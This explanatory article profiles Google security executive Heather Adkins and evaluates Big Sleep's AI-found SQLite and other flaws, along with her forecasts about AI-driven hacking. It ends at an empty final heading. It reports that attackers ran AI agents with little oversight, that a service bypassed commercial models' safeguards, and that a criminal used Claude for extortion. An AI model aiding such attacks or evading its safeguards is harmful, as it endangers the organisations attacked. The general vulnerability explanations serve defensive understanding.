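# Heather Adkins on AI-driven vulnerability discovery and cyber defense at Google

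## Who is Heather Adkins, and what does her work at Google involve?

Heather Adkins is a vice president of security engineering at Google. She joined the company in 2002, became a founding member of its security team, and led the response when hackers working from China broke into Google's network at the end of 2009. From 2022 to January 2025, she was deputy chair of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major computer break-ins. She announced the first batch of software flaws found by Big Sleep, Google's AI bug-finding agent, and has warned that AI could make attacks too fast for current defenses.

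Google gives Adkins's title as "VP, Security Engineering" on its author page, *Heather Adkins, VP, Security Engineering*, and SiliconANGLE (2026) used the same title in March 2026 when quoting a post on encryption that she co-wrote. In Google's *The One With Heather Adkins*, a podcast episode from November 2025, she said that she leads the company's Office of Cybersecurity Resilience and oversees the people who work on security at Google. *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, an outside briefing by Evron, Mogull and Lee (2026), listed her in April 2026 as a contributing author with the title "CISO, Google". A CISO, or chief information security officer, is the executive in charge of an organization's security. That fits the job she describes, but the briefing's contributors speak only for themselves, and Google's own title for her is vice president. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power,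 has a separate CISO, Chris Betz, whom Zorz (2026) interviewed in *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security*.

### From a small internet provider to Google

Adkins was studying biology in northern California and working at a small internet service provider when hackers broke into its Unix servers. Braue (2021), in *How Google Builds Its World Class Security Team*, quotes her as calling the experience "super exciting". She told Neagle (2019), in *How a data hack led Heather Adkins to her career*, that she mostly wanted to know how the hackers did it. In *About the Editors*, a page of her later book, Google credits her with an extensive background in systems and network administration. The company recruited her in 2002.

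The company then had two products. Its first major denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with traffic to knock it offline, came while most of the staff were away on the annual ski trip. Adkins and a handful of colleagues spent a couple of days writing scripts by hand to trace the traffic. She told Braue that the early leadership, herself included, was "not ready". She went on to develop Google's first security assurance programs, according to InfoconDB's *Heather Adkins*, a biography in a database of conference talks. By 2019 she was director of information security, and she became a vice president in 2022.

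Much of her work has been in detection and response, which means noticing intruders, finding out what they have done and getting them out. She explained on Google's podcast that this differs from repairing an ordinary outage, which an engineer fixes as soon as the cause is found, because an intruder can react to the repair. The security team therefore first tries to establish where the attack began and which machines and data the intruder has touched, and only then cuts off all access at once. The team also keeps its notes out of the general outage tracker, because the intruder may be reading it. The other half of the job is limiting what a break-in can achieve. She told Naraine (2021), in a *Q&A* for the podcast Security Conversations, that Google tries to be able to rebuild any machine within a couple of hours, so that an employee's click on a bad link sets the attacker back more than it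 sets Google back.

### The 2010 breach and what followed

Google faced a much harder case in December 2009, which the journalist Nicole Perlroth reconstructed from interviews in a book that Literary Hub excerpted as *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google*. The company had just set new tripwires across its network, and they were producing many false alarms. An intern noticed one signal that kept moving between employees' computers, faster than any attack the team had seen. At first the engineers suspected an insider. Adkins and her boss, Eric Grosse, brought in Mandiant, a firm that investigates breaches, and pulled in engineers from across Google until some 250 employees were working on it.

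Investigators found that the intrusion had begun in the Beijing office, where several employees had clicked on a link in a chat message. The link opened a website in Taiwan that attacked Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser through a flaw that had no fix at the time. Encrypted malware then let the attackers move through Google's network. Investigators came to suspect a group that Mandiant had encountered before and that worked under contract for the Chinese government.

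Google disclosed the attack on January 12, 2010, saying that it came from China and that the thieves had taken intellectual property. In *"Aurora" Response Recommendations*, a guide for other victims, Stamos (2010) reported that Google had notified more than 30 other companies and that later investigations put the number of possible targets above one hundred. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora.

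Adkins drew a lesson from the attack about network design. Companies usually put a firewall around the office and let the machines inside trust one another. In Security Boulevard's *Avast Hacker Archives Episode 9* (2021), she calls this "the bonbon model", hard on the outside and soft in the middle. Once the attackers had one employee's computer in Beijing, they were inside the firewall. Google responded by protecting each machine separately and making users and devices prove their identity wherever they were, an approach the industry calls zero trust. She told Naraine that this took Google ten years, partly because the company had to invent much of the technology.

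Adkins drew on some of this experience for *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, which she and about 100 others wrote and released in April 2020. Unusually for a technical book, each chapter paired a security expert with an expert in reliability, the discipline of keeping services running. While working on the book, Adkins noticed that the two fields had often arrived at the same solution. For example, a wrong number in a configuration file can take a website down whether an employee typed it by accident or on purpose, and having a second person review the change guards against both.

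### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of a computer security board similar to the standing US body that investigates aviation crashes and publishes their causes. Adkins welcomed the idea. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, with 15 members from government and industry. PBS's *Homeland Security creates new cyber safety board to review hacks* reported that Robert Silvers, a senior official at the department, was chair and Adkins was his deputy.

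The board first reviewed Log4j, an open-source component used in a vast range of software. A flaw in it had let attackers easily seize control of anything from web servers to industrial equipment. The board's July 2022 report described, among other problems, organizations struggling to keep up with the repairs, or "patching fatigue," as quoted by HSToday. A second review covered the hacking group Lapsus$.

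The third and harshest review concerned Microsoft, whose Exchange Online email service Chinese intruders had breached in the summer of 2023. Adkins had no part in it, so the board's criticism of Microsoft should not count as hers. Silvers told Lawfare that she had stepped aside because Google competes directly with Microsoft, and that Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, had taken her place. Alperovitch said in the official announcement, *Cyber Safety Review Board releases report on Microsoft Online Exchange incident* (2024), that industry had linked the same intruders to Operation Aurora, which had also figured in Adkins's career.

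President Trump dismissed all the board's members on his first full day back in office, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported. Adkins was in her second term. Homeland Security ended every membership on its advisory boards that week, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), so the decision did not single out Adkins or this board. The dismissals interrupted the board's investigation into how Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several US telephone companies, according to SecurityWeek, which named Adkins among the members. In November 2026 members of both parties in Congress proposed a new review board for AI as well as cybersecurity, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

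### The life of a software flaw

Log4j and the Internet Explorer attack both involved mistakes in code. A programmer could make such a mistake in a messaging app written in C, a language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. The programmer sets aside 64 bytes for the sender's name and copies in whatever name arrives without checking its length. Nearly every name fits, but an 80-byte name runs 16 bytes past the end of its space and overwrites whatever the program stored there. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. It is one kind of **memory-safety flaw**, an error that lets a program read or write memory outside the area meant for it.

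The mistake is a **vulnerability** if someone can use it to make the app do something its owner does not want. If the 16 overwritten bytes include the address of the next instruction the app will run, an attacker can choose the end of the "name" to replace that address and make the app run code they chose. The message that does this is an **exploit**. Modern operating systems make this harder, for example by shuffling the layout of memory, and attackers often need to combine several flaws to get past these defenses.

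Someone may find the mistake by reading the code or by **fuzzing**, automated testing that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. A fuzzer would send the app empty names, names full of strange symbols and very long names until one of the long ones crashed it. The engineers could then trace the crash to the faulty copying step. Fuzzing is less effective at finding flaws that cause no crash, or that appear only after a sequence of inputs that random changes rarely produce.

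What happens next depends on who finds the vulnerability. While the app's makers don't know about it, it is a **zero-day**. No fix exists, so a spy or criminal with an exploit can use it even against people who have kept everything up to date. A well-meaning researcher usually chooses **coordinated disclosure**, telling the makers privately and giving them a set time, often 90 days, to fix the flaw before publishing the details. The deadline exists because some makers would otherwise put off the work.

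The **patch**, the change that removes the vulnerability, might here be a single line that rejects names longer than 64 bytes. Once it is released, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the app and work out how to attack users who have not yet updated. In November 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, described exploit_agent, an AI system it had found on an exposed server. The system examined developers' updates, identified the flaws they fixed and built attacks on machines still running the old code, as Matthews (2026) reported in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. Google did not say how many break-ins succeeded.

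Installing patches is often the slowest step. Adkins's favorite example is dnsmasq, a small, little-known open-source program that runs in an enormous number of devices, some of them in space. If it has a bug, she told Naraine, "we have to patch the whole world." Businesses also have to test updates before trusting them, and many fell behind years ago. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using, so that government offices that cannot install every patch can start with those.

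### The same weaknesses after two decades

Well before AI became the main subject of her interviews, Adkins already thought that fixing flaws one at a time would never be enough. In May 2021 she compared recent break-ins with those in *The Cuckoo's Egg*, Cliff Stoll's account of an early hacking investigation, and told Naraine that it was "the same post-mortem over and over again". She saw progress, especially in two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. But people were still leaving systems unpatched, and open-source security was the problem she most wished the field had solved by then.

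She made the point more fully in December 2024 on a podcast from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank (IST, *The Offense-Defense Balance*, 2024). Looking back on 22 years at Google, she said the flaws were mostly the ones she had started with, and she described "25 very stubborn weaknesses" that the industry did not know how to deal with. (The number is probably a reference to the list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses published by MITRE, a research organization.) The attacks had changed far more than the flaws, becoming more numerous and more damaging, with more serious attackers behind them. In her view, the industry had spent those decades putting "band aids" on the problems when it should have fixed their root causes.

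Going to the root means making a whole class of mistake difficult or impossible. Cross-site scripting, one of the weaknesses she named, is possible when a website shows one user's text to others without cleaning it first. An attacker can then submit code that runs in other visitors' browsers. A company can pay specialists to check every page's code for the error, or it can give its developers a template system that cleans all text automatically. Adkins wants specialists to build such systems instead of auditing line by line, and she told IST that Google had been very successful in reducing cross-site scripting this way. Languages such as Rust can similarly prevent the overflow in the messaging app, because their safeguards stop ordinary code from writing past the end of its space. Adkins wrote on Bluesky that memory safety will come "over the long haul", and linked to an update on Chrome's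 replacement of a font-handling component with one in Rust.

Adkins also argues for prevention on the grounds that today's developers introduced most of the vulnerabilities that now receive a public catalogue number and a patch. She said she had seen "a few studies" that support this but did not name them. If she is right, safer tools for new code would shrink the problem fairly soon, even with decades of old code still in use. Her view that attackers have little need for anything new has better support. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Matthews in November 2026 that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but with much greater speed and scale. However, Hultquist is her colleague, and a known, unfixed issue need not belong to one of her 25 classes. In 2021, she estimated that the deeper repair would take 10 to 20 years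 for the open-source supply chain alone.

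## What has Big Sleep found, and how strong is the evidence?

Old code will stay in use until the deeper repair is done, and Google built Big Sleep to help find the flaws in it. The agent was developed by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and Project Zero, Google's team that looks for zero-days in widely used software. Adkins announced one batch of its results but did not build it. There is good evidence that Big Sleep finds real flaws in heavily tested code. The evidence for Google's larger claim, that the agent helped stop an attack before it happened, is mostly Google's own account.

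### How the agent works

Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, an experiment that Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero described in June 2024. They thought earlier tests had underestimated language models by not letting them work the way people do. Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2, for instance, gave a model an entire source file and required a single input that would break the program, with no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand gave the model a security researcher's tools and let it experiment.

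The model reads code through a browser that can show any function and list the places that use it, then writes down a guess about what might go wrong, such as an unchecked length. It can run a short Python script to build an input that should trigger the error. It then runs the program on that input under a debugger, which can pause at a chosen line and show the values in memory. If nothing happens, the model revises its guess and tries again. If the program crashes, the model files a report, and a separate controller checks that the crash occurs. The researchers also compile the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts it when it touches memory it shouldn't, which exposes errors that might otherwise go unnoticed.

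The automatic check is the main reason to take the agent's results seriously. A language model can write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist, but an imaginary flaw won't crash the program. The check also lets the researchers run many separate attempts and keep the ones that succeed, which they found far more efficient than asking a model to weigh several ideas in a single run.

Glazunov and Brand reported that their approach, Naptime, raised scores on Meta's benchmark by up to 20 times. That figure overstates the gain because it compares one attempt in Meta's setup with many in theirs. On the buffer-overflow tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's paper and a perfect 1.00 with Naptime and 20 attempts. With 20 attempts and no tools it scored 0.20, so the like-for-like gain was fivefold, which is still large. On the harder memory-corruption tasks, the same model scored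 0.76 with Naptime, but this fell to 0.55 after the researchers removed an unintended easy solution from some of the puzzles. They called the models' research "rather basic" and pointed out that each puzzle was certain to contain a bug, whereas much of real security work is finding the right place to look.

Variant analysis, which starts from a known, fixed flaw and searches for similar ones that remain, avoids some of that difficulty. The past fix gives the model a starting point and a reasonable theory that a programmer who made a mistake once has probably made it again nearby. Attackers were already doing this by hand. Exploits kept appearing for near-copies of patched flaws, and Project Zero concluded that fuzzing was not catching them. Willison (2024), an outside developer, singled out this fit between language models and variant analysis as a key insight in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*,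 a note on the project.

### The SQLite flaw of 2024

The team tried the method on SQLite, an open-source database engine built into many programs. In November, Google Project Zero (2024) explained that the researchers had collected recent changes to SQLite's code, discarded the trivial ones, and given the agent each remaining change with the programmer's description of it. They asked the agent to look for related problems in the current version.

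The flaw it found was in a function of `generate_series`, a SQLite extension that produces a run of numbers as though they were a table. SQLite refers to a table's columns by number, starting at zero, and uses −1 to mean the row's built-in identifier. The function did not allow for −1. It subtracts one from the column number and uses the result as a position in a short list in memory. For −1 the result is −2, so the function writes two places before the list begins. This is a buffer underflow, the reverse of the overflow in the messaging app. In the team's tests, the stray write altered part of a pointer, a stored memory address that the program went on to use. An attacker who can change such an address may be able to take over the program.

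The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, started from a large change to how SQLite handles certain search conditions and suggested that the new code might mix them up. Its first test failed because it relied on a module that the researchers had not installed. The agent then looked for a built-in alternative and chose `generate_series`, which happened to contain the flaw. The team noted that, until the program crashed, the agent had been "quite vague" about the error it was trying to trigger. Afterwards it explained the cause correctly and wrote a one-line query that triggered the flaw: `SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1`. Luck played some part, though the team observed that human researchers also often find one bug while looking for another.

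The crash occurred in a test build of SQLite, which contains a check that stops the program when the column number is out of range. Release builds omit this check. The agent therefore demonstrated the bug, but the researchers had to work out how dangerous it was. They judged it "likely exploitable" but did not publish an exploit. SQLite's developers fixed the bug in early October, on the day they received the report. The code had not yet reached an official release, so ordinary users were never at risk.

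Such a simple bug had gone unnoticed partly because nobody had aimed a fuzzer at it. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, was testing SQLite without the `generate_series` extension, and another test program contained an older version of the function that did not have the flaw. The team then ran AFL, a well-known fuzzer, on the flawed code for 150 CPU-hours, or about six days on one processor core. It still missed the bug, even though the team had made sure that its sample inputs included the relevant keywords. Extra hints helped only when a sample was already very close to the crashing query.

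This is limited evidence against fuzzing because AFL is poorly suited to database queries. Most of its alterations produce text that SQLite rejects at once. The team acknowledged this and thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be "at least as effective" as Big Sleep. The team did not report how many of the agent's runs failed or how much computing they used, so the experiment doesn't show which method needed less computing. It does show that the agent could find a real memory-safety flaw that existing tests had missed in newly written code from a popular, heavily fuzzed project.

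Google worded its claim to a first carefully. The team believed that this was "the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown exploitable memory ...". Most of those qualifiers are necessary. Earlier that year Team Atlanta, competing in a US government contest for AI security tools, had discovered another bug in SQLite, a null-pointer dereference, which usually does no more than crash a program. Project Zero chose SQLite in the hope of finding something more serious. The word "agent" also distinguishes the find from a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which Google (2024) described later that November as one of the first in critical software that language models had discovered. In that case, AI had helped to write the code that connects a fuzzer to its target, and the fuzzer did the searching.

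### CVE-2025-6965, the attack Google says it foiled

Nobody was attacking the 2024 flaw. In July 2025, Google made the more ambitious claim that it had foiled an attempt to exploit another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965 (a CVE number identifies a vulnerability in the standard public catalogue). Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *A summer of security* that attackers already knew of the flaw and were about to use it. He believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to "directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild".

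A Google spokesperson gave a fuller account in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but "could not immediately identify the vulnerability". It passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify the flaw. Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence work, added in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing the job would have had to study two versions of open-source code by hand. The searchers therefore knew there was a flaw to find, and they seem to have had a fair idea of where it was. This is easier than searching a whole codebase without leads and, like variant analysis, it gives the model a place to start.

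Google also gave Big Sleep more credit in its public statements than in the formal record of the flaw. Walker wrote that Big Sleep had discovered it, but in MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), Google named Vlad Stolyarov of its Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

The flaw is in how SQLite handles queries that compute totals or averages. For these, SQLite keeps a numbered list of the columns involved. One part of the code stored a column's number in 16 bits, which can hold values only up to 32,767. If a query refers to more columns than that, the number wraps around and turns negative, and SQLite reads and writes memory outside the list. Google concluded in a technical report released in August 2025 that an attacker could use the flaw to run their own code. Coopersmith (2025) passed on the report in *SQLite*, a message to a security mailing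 list.

The attacker must first get SQLite to run a query of their choosing. SQLite's developers think this rules out most applications, since the application normally writes the queries itself and an outsider would need a separate flaw to insert one. The exceptions they know of are Chrome and Safari, which let web pages run queries inside a restricted environment. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* rated the flaw "Important" rather than "Critical" for similar reasons. Walker called it critical, but the catalogue entry Google published the same day listed its severity as 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high, with high attack complexity and reduced urgency.

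Outsiders can confirm that the flaw was real, that it was serious in the right circumstances, and that SQLite's developers fixed it around the end of June 2025, but not that Google "foiled" an attack. That is Google's own interpretation of evidence that only Google has seen. Google did not identify the attackers or describe the traces they left. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to give technical details, and notes that it was unclear what GTIG had told Big Sleep or how Google knew that an attack was coming. Its reporter found no reports of anyone ever exploiting an SQLite flaw in real attacks. Secrecy is normal in this work, because publishing the traces would show the attackers how Google had spotted them.

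Some indirect evidence turned up a year later. On June 1, 2026, Google released a fix for an Android flaw, CVE-2025-48595, and warned that it might be under "limited, targeted exploitation", according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Android security advisory* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the next day. The Android flaw looks very much like the SQLite one. A developer's post, Divested's *Android Patch Gap Absurdity* (2026), calls the two "identical" and says that Android's fix is to move to the SQLite release that repaired CVE-2025-6965. OSV's database entry *ASB-A-430889718* (2026) shows that the fix changes the same faulty function, but also many others. According to that entry, an attacker could use the Android flaw to gain greater privileges on a phone, which is a more plausible use than most of those SQLite's developers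 consider.

If the two are the same, the warning supports Google's statement that attackers had taken an interest in the flaw. It could also weaken the claim to have stopped them, because attackers may have used the flaw before SQLite fixed it, or afterwards against phones that had not received the fix. By Divested's count, Android's public update came 339 days after SQLite's fix. Final (2026), posting for GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, objected to press reports of a new zero-day and blamed the delay on Google's patching system. Alternatively, the warning may merely reflect the intelligence Google had gathered in 2025, as a commenter guessed in a note preserved by CIRCL (2026). In that case, it adds no independent evidence.

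### The 20 flaws Adkins announced

On August 4, 2025, Adkins announced that Big Sleep had found and reported 20 vulnerabilities in popular open-source software. They included flaws in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process audio and video, and ImageMagick, which does similar work for images. This was the first batch that Google announced together, but Big Sleep had found the `generate_series` flaw ten months earlier and helped to find CVE-2025-6965 in June, so some press reports were wrong to call the 20 its first finds. In later texts under Adkins's name, including an essay she wrote with two co-authors that autumn, the count is "dozens", which is an overstatement unless it includes later discoveries.

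Google at first withheld details of the 20 flaws. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* attributed this to the usual rules of coordinated disclosure. Readers of the announcement therefore could not judge how serious the flaws were. Google lists Big Sleep's finds on a public issue tracker and later publishes the details there, so outsiders can eventually examine each one. This makes the announcement easier to test than the claim about the foiled attack.

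There was good reason to be cautious about any AI tool that reported bugs in bulk, because people who maintain open-source projects had been complaining about reports of flaws that a language model had made up, each of which took time to disprove. A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that a human expert reviewed every Big Sleep report before it went out, although the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without help. Vlad Ionescu, whose startup RunSybil also builds AI bug hunters, had warned about reports that look valuable but are worthless. He nevertheless told TechCrunch that Big Sleep was "legit", because its team knew how to find bugs and had the computing power to do it.

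The reproduced crash and the human review together make it unlikely that many of the 20 were imaginary. FFmpeg's developers had to deal with theirs. In *fuzzer and security issues*, a message to the project's mailing list that August, Michael mentioned Big Sleep's reports when describing a stream of security issues that was helping to delay the next release.

It is harder to tell whether the flaws mattered. SQLite's developers complain that bug hunters tend to exaggerate because they gain prestige, and sometimes money, from the number and severity of the vulnerabilities they report. The developers consider almost all the SQLite bugs in the public catalogue to be ordinary bugs that give an attacker no new power. Google has an interest in reporting many flaws, but SQLite's developers also have an interest in playing down flaws in their own product. A reproducible crash shows that a bug exists,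 but not whether an attacker could reach it in a real application or what they would gain.

### Google's bug-finding in late 2026

After Big Sleep found a SQLite bug in 2024, ITPro advised readers not to expect game-changing AI bug hunters soon, and Project Zero said a good fuzzer would probably do as well. Both assessments are now out of date. Google still names Big Sleep among its defensive tools, including in its 2026 announcement of a GTIG report on attackers, but it now uses several models and agents for this work across the company.

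In July 2026 Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small, cheap model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In tests on V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, the model found 55 separate confirmed issues, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026). Ten of these had been missed by both Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google uses the model on the code of Chrome, Android, YouTube and its cloud and advertising businesses. The Big Sleep team contributed a separate test of critical and hard-to-find flaws, according to Google DeepMind (2026). The new model found the 55 issues, so they should not count toward Big Sleep's total. They are better evidence of progress than a benchmark score, because Google's engineers have to fix whatever the model finds in Chrome.

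Google has become more careful about who gets its strongest models first. In September 2026 it launched the Fairwind Program, which gives a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security companies access to advanced Gemini models, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* argues that a model that can find vulnerabilities quickly is equally useful to an attacker, so hospitals, telephone companies and governments should have a head start. Partners can also use the models in CodeMender, Google DeepMind's agent for writing and checking patches.

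Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in late October and gave these vetted defenders access first. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a vulnerability benchmark, and that Google said it beat rival companies' models. Google DeepMind has since added "Gemini 4 Carbon is now available" to its list of announcements, which suggests that Google has opened the model to more customers and that the defenders' head start may have been short.

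## Does Adkins think AI favors attackers or defenders?

Adkins expects AI to help attackers first but believes defenders can still come out ahead if they learn to repair software quickly enough. She has described the contest as a race since 2024 and has not predicted a winner. Google similarly argues that trusted defenders should get its strongest models first because they need a head start on attackers. Adkins's most alarming prediction, that AI could break cyber defense by late February 2026, had not come true by then, but much of what worried her about the technology arrived within the next nine months.

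### The race as she saw it in 2024

In December 2024, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, asked Adkins on his podcast whether attackers were using AI in new ways. She said she hadn't "seen anything novel", largely because the old methods worked so well. Attackers were using AI to write better phishing messages and to make deepfakes that could fool a company's help desk. She said she might be missing something, since Google sees little of how people use models developed outside the West. She also suspected from the rising number of zero-days that someone had automated part of the search for them, though she didn't know whether language models were involved.

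Adkins thought that because both sides can use AI to look for software flaws, the winner would be whoever "runs faster at the software vulnerability problem". For defenders, this includes fixing the flaws as well as finding them. Reiner mentioned a security chief who expected discoveries to increase tenfold within a year, and doubted that anyone could keep up. Adkins replied that this problem was not new, and predicted "a difficult couple of years".

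A hypothetical example shows why the speed of repair matters. Suppose a software maker releases a patch on day 0 and a hospital installs it on day 40. If attackers need until day 30 to turn the patch into an exploit, they have 10 days to attack the hospital. If AI lets them finish on day 2, they have 38 days. Even an instant exploit would give them only two more days, whereas installing the patch on day 5 would leave them just three days in total. Adkins said that "we cannot slow down attacker discovery", and argued that businesses would have to accept more frequent and automatic updates.

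Faster patching doesn't help against zero-days, so there defenders have to find the flaw first or limit the damage.

Adkins doubted that the most serious attackers would hand their work to AI agents soon. An agent might stop doing what its owner wanted, reveal who sent it, or report its owner to the police. She compared this loss of control with SQL Slammer and Conficker, computer worms that spread so widely that their makers could no longer control them. Government hackers badly want to avoid getting caught, and an agent may not understand everything that this requires.

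This argument has held up only partly. In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a group with suspected links to China that used two agent systems against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents moved between scanning tools and checked possible flaws with little human oversight, so at least one serious group seems to have accepted the risk. But attackers who rely on commercial models can give themselves away. GTIG watched the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits, and Google disables accounts it catches misusing Gemini. Criminals cannot always avoid this by buying a model on the black market. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, ran on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed.

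### The six-month warning

Adkins sounded far more worried in late August 2025. She and Gadi Evron, who was building an AI security company called Knostic, published a warning on LinkedIn titled *The AI Vulnerability Cataclysm is Coming*. "Within six months, AI could make exploitation so fast it breaks cyber defense," they wrote (Adkins and Evron, 2025).

Most of their evidence came from that summer. An AI system made by the company XBOW had reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems had found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours, and the teams' tools were now free for anyone to use. Big Sleep had found dozens more. Programmers were using AI assistants to produce large amounts of insecure code. The Russian hacking group APT28 had released malware that used a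 language model to write its commands.

XBOW, DARPA and Google were all looking for flaws so that someone could fix them. Their results showed that AI could find vulnerabilities, and it was reasonable to expect attackers to try the same. But APT28 was the only attacker on the list, and malware that gets commands from a model falls far short of exploiting flaws too fast for anyone to defend against. These examples were weak evidence for the post's claim that attackers were "already in their AI singularity moment". Evron also had a commercial interest in companies taking the threat seriously.

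The two authors were less certain than their title suggests. They put the cataclysm six months away, "but hopefully longer", and thought defenders might win if defensive AI caught up. They acknowledged that fuzzing and static analysis, which inspects code without running it, still outperformed many AI agents. They wrote that AI "could" break defenses but gave no probability, so strictly speaking no outcome could prove them wrong. A fairer test is whether, by the end of February 2026, attackers were using AI to exploit flaws too quickly for ordinary defenses to work.

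### Why an AI hacker need not be brilliant

On October 8, the trade publication CSO published a fuller argument by Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), the essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, reposted it on his blog, Schneier on Security. The three argued that an AI agent can be useful to attackers without being better than a skilled human hacker, because it needs to excel in only one of four respects: speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

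An agent of average skill could, for example, try the same simple attack on thousands of companies overnight. That takes speed and scale but very little sophistication, and a criminal might earn more from it than from one sophisticated break-in. An agent has scope if it can handle a whole attack, from finding a way in to writing the ransom note. The authors expected AI to excel eventually in speed, scale, sophistication and scope, which would give ordinary criminals abilities that had been rare and expensive. They also thought attackers might start looking for new vulnerabilities during an operation instead of months beforehand.

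They had better evidence of real attacks than the August post did. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had reported that a criminal used Claude at every stage of an extortion campaign, including to break into networks, collect passwords, choose which data to steal and work out how much to demand. A team of researchers had also shown that they could quickly reproduce hundreds of known vulnerabilities from public information. Their result is the most relevant to the hospital example because it suggests that exploits really could be ready on day 2.

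The essay is less consistent about how good the agents already were. It says that agents "sometimes surpass even elite human hackers", but a few paragraphs later it says the most skilled people will probably keep an edge for now. It says without qualification that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch, then ends by calling its scenarios "all speculations". Adkins was one of three authors, so the stronger phrases may not be hers.

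### A milder forecast by the end of 2025

She was calmer when she spoke without co-authors that autumn. She told Google's podcast on November 11 that attackers mostly used language models as businesses did, such as to translate a phishing email. Some had begun using models to rewrite their malware for each use, which makes it harder for antivirus software to recognize. In a report that month, Google called such malware "still nascent". Adkins still only feared a fully automated attack, in which someone tells an AI to hack a company and it does the rest. "It's real. It's coming," she said, but people shouldn't be scared by it.

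She was calm partly because language models readily waste time on approaches that don't work, so each extra barrier inside a network gives an AI intruder another chance to go wrong. She also pointed out that companies' red teams, the hackers they pay to attack them, would get the same tools as attackers, so defenders could practice.

On December 8, Google's Cloud Security Podcast released an episode with Adkins about the "AI hacking singularity". The hosts asked how much of the idea was hyperbole and why it might not happen, according to the episode notes (Google, 2025). She still thought complete attack tools were on their way, according to The Register's account, reposted as ThreatCluster's *AI-powered cyberattack kits are 'just a matter of time,' warns Google exec*. She most feared a model that someone could tell to hack any company and that would gain full control of a machine there within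 a week. If that happened, she expected "a slow ramp" over six to 18 months. She said the change "may not feel as shocking" because defenders were adopting the same tools, but added that things could go very differently.

These remarks are hard to reconcile with a cataclysm within three months. The Register also reported that she thought reliable, large-scale automated attacks were probably still a few years away, which doesn't fit well even with her own estimate of 18 months.

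Her worst case was a worm that spread by itself and encrypted computers everywhere for ransom. She could also imagine something like Conficker, a worm that caused panic but did little damage, or even a well-meaning person releasing a worm that fixed bugs. Her colleague Anton Chuvakin was more concerned about a "Metasploit moment". About 20 years ago, the Metasploit toolkit made prewritten exploits easy to use, and an AI equivalent could turn many unskilled people into capable attackers.

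### How this compares with Google's position

Google has been more optimistic in public. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, it launched an AI Cyber Defense Initiative and argued that AI could help reverse the "defender's dilemma", in which defenders have to stop every attack but an attacker needs only one to succeed. Adkins helped present this message by discussing the initiative on a Cybersecurity Ventures podcast. When Reiner raised the same idea that December, though, she talked about what attackers were doing and did not say whether AI would reverse the dilemma.

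Her position and the company's are compatible if defenders benefit later than attackers do. Chuvakin, who works in Google Cloud's security office, said in 2026 that AI would favor defenders in the long run, according to Expert Insights' *Google Cloud's Anton Chuvakin*. Adkins thinks the result depends on how fast people repair software, and she has been more willing to say that the years before then will be bad.

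Google also sells security products, which gives it a financial reason to sound both worried and hopeful. In November 2026 it announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a short post that also promotes its AI Threat Defense product. The threat may still be as real as Google thinks.

### What had happened by the deadline

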